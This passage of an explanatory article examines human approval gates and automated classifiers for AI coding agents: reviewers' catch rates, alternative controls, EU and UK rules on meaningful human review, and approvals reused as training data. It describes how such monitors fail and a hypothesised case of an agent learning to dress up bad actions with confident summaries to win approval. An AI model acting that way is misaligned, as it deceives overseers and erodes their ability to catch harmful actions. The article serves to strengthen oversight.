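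Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support the reviewer. A product could ask users to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or show related changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues would also choose reviewers who don't benefit when the agent finishes, and remove productivity targets that put careful reviewers at a disadvantage. Employers could give reviewers who miss planted errors a break or retraining.

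Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or short studies of chatbots. It doesn't show how much any of these measures would raise the catch rate for agents' actions. Users may also dislike measures that make them think harder. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the data to judge their performance.

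The vendors have measured more, but over a shorter period. Anthropic compared its classifier with people's current performance, which can't show whether those people could still judge a difficult case after two years of rarely being asked to. Losing that skill may be tolerable if a classifier can learn to recognise the errors that matter, but it would be much more serious if recognising the worst errors takes knowledge that only an experienced person has.

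Anthropic also still sees a role for human review. In March, it called the classifier's 17% miss rate "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they were answering prompt after prompt during other work, whereas a developer who changes a live database once a week can spend an hour on the change.

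The value of that hour depends on how much it improves the review. Suppose a bad production change does $1 million of harm, stopping a good one loses $5,000, and 0.1% of changes are bad. A 30-second review that catches 13.6% of bad changes and rejects 3% of good ones would lose about $14 per change. A 50-minute review that catches 60%, with the same false rejections, would gain about $400 per change after subtracting its $50 cost. The 60% is invented. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for careful reviewers, so its advice is based on judgement.

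### What could replace a weak gate

Besides asking a person to approve every action or trusting a classifier, a company can use several other controls that need less human attention or call for it at a better moment.

| Change | Main cost | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, richer approvals | More time per request | A filter that selects the right requests |
| Review of plans | Time before work starts | A check that the agent follows the plan |
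| Audits of a random sample | Expert time after the event | Full logs, and faults that recur |
| Reversible actions | Storage and delay | A tested way to undo each change |
| Narrower permissions | Set-up and blocked work | Tasks whose needs are predictable |

People could give **fewer, more thorough approvals** because most prompts are unnecessary. At 30 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take a person six hours. If people saw only the three requests that Auto-review couldn't settle, they could spend 20 minutes on each and save five hours. But nobody would see the bad actions that Auto-review approves. A company could also show reviewers a small random share of the approved requests to help estimate how many bad actions Auto-review misses.

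**Reviewing plans** lets people redirect the agent before it acts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers do much of their oversight this way, by revising plans with the agent, suggesting solutions and steering it away from problems before it starts. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can't edit files until the user approves a plan. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do. A plan to "update the records" doesn't rule out deleting some of them, so software should compare the agent's later actions with the approved plan and request approval again when they differ.

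**Audits** give reviewers more time and let them see what happened, but come too late to prevent the first harm. They work best on faults that recur. If auditors check a random 1% of actions, a fault that occurs 100 times has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that occurs 300 times has a 95% chance. The sample would almost certainly miss a single leaked password. Auditors also need records that don't depend on the agent's summary. Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions and tool results, and OpenAI uses these records with an AI model that sorts security alerts for its staff.

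**Making actions reversible** reduces the harm from every bad action, including those that people and classifiers miss. If a backup lowers the average harm in the earlier worked example from $10,000 to $100, the human gate breaks even only when about 7.7% of actions are bad, up from 0.081%. For most agents, the company could then remove the gate. A backup should count only if someone has tested restoring from it, and it can't undo sending a confidential email. Hsu and colleagues rate external messages as hard to reverse and payments as irreversible, so the company should keep approvals for those actions longest.

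**Narrower permissions** work however tired the user is. OpenAI's own configuration lets Codex reach expected websites, blocks some others, and asks about unfamiliar ones. It also allows commands that only read information about code changes or servers. OpenAI advises users to allow precise commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, and to avoid allowing broad ones such as `python`. However, somebody has to update the limits whenever the agent needs a new tool. Security staff may be better than users at writing these limits, since Yan's participants blocked less overreach when they set their own rules.

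These controls also fail in different ways, so a company might combine them. A permission limit may not block a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount, and an audit could find the error only after the payment was made. The company might give an agent read-only access to most systems, make its edits reversible, audit a sample of its actions, and keep human approval for payments above a certain size. That would leave few enough requests for people to examine each one properly.

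### What the law asks of a sign-off

Some human approvals are subject to legal requirements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), and override or reverse the result. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

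Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, and most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category. Under the original Act, these duties would apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A company needs to check which date applies to its kind of system.

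Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is narrower. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions the law authorises. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rule by adding token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

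The Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends refusing a loan, even if a bank employee approves the refusal.

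In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions but keep safeguards, including the right to human intervention. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, has long advised that reviewers should weigh a system's recommendation and be able to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

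Hsu and colleagues note that US federal banking agencies, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, so banks can't use it as a standard of review.

### Could these measures serve as evidence?

A high approval rate is weak evidence of token review, because the recommendations may be good. Planting test cases addresses the legal question more directly. Suppose a bank adds 200 wrong loan refusals and 200 correct ones to its reviewers' work. None of these test refusals takes effect. If reviewers overturn 120 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the correct ones, the bank can show that their decisions depend on the merits of the application. If they overturn 10 of each, their involvement looks like the token gesture the guidelines describe.

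To help with the SCHUFA test, the bank could show the same practice applications to different reviewers and randomly vary whether the recommendation is to lend or to refuse. The more closely the final decisions follow the recommendation, the more strongly the reviewers draw on it. Anthropic used the same method in its trial with professional analysts.

Tests with planted errors are not enough to show that the bank meets its other legal requirements. A reviewer who catches most of the errors may still lack the authority to overturn a real decision, or may have access to too little of the applicant's file. An average catch rate is also weak evidence that anyone properly considered a particular applicant, so the bank would also need a record of what the reviewer saw and did in that case.

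Some companies may also prefer not to run these tests, because the results can count against them. A bank that finds a 13.6% catch rate, for example, has evidence that its human safeguard barely works. A regulator could remove the incentive to avoid testing by requiring the tests.

### Blame for errors that nobody could have caught

When a company keeps an approval step that adds little information, its reviewers may become the "liability sponges" that Crootof and colleagues warn about. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

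An approval log makes it easy to blame the user for a harmful action, because it records their name beside it. In the invoice case, the log would show that the user approved sending report.csv to the auditor. It might not show that the prompt gave no indication that the file contained raw invoice rows. To judge the user fairly, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed at the time, how many requests the user had already answered, and how long they had to answer this one.

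Planted tests show how often other reviewers make the same mistake. If 86% of reviewers approve a dangerous command under the same conditions, one more approval is poor evidence that the reviewer was unusually careless, and much better evidence of a problem with the approval gate, which the company designed or chose. If 95% of reviewers reject the command, an approval is stronger evidence that the reviewer was careless.

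Some reviewers deserve blame, such as one who has the facts and the time to check a payment but approves it as a favour to a friend. Removing all responsibility would also weaken reviewers' incentive to pay attention. But holding reviewers responsible can only improve decisions they could have made differently.

### When approvals become training data or permissions

A careless approval can do further damage if software reuses it. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals could become part of that feedback. If a company rewarded an agent for each approved action, and its reviewers caught 13.6% of bad actions and rejected 3% of good ones, the agent would be rewarded for 86.4% of its bad actions and 97% of its good ones. The agent would still learn to prefer good actions, but only slightly.

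An agent trained on human approvals could earn more of them by making its bad actions look better. If a confident summary raised the approval rate for bad actions from 86.4% to 95%, training would reinforce confident summaries. Tired reviewers would then find requests even easier to approve, and their approvals would further reinforce this behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed agent. They would allow approvals as a training signal only if developers check them against an independent measure of how well people review.

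The same problem can affect tests of automated reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review accepted 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's users had approved. This figure shows how rarely Auto-review would obstruct those users, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a reviewer that correctly refused a dangerous command would score lower if the user had approved the command without reading it.

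An earlier approval can also lead a classifier to make a mistake later in the session. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes allowed a dangerous action partly because the user had approved a similar one before. So a person who reflexively approves one risky command may make the classifier more likely to allow a similar one that the person never sees. Codex's override reduces this risk by covering only one exact action and one retry.

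A careless approval affects the most actions when it grants a standing permission. A product could reduce the damage by making these permissions expire and showing users what each one has allowed before they renew it. It could also block a standing permission when the user answered the prompt in half a second.
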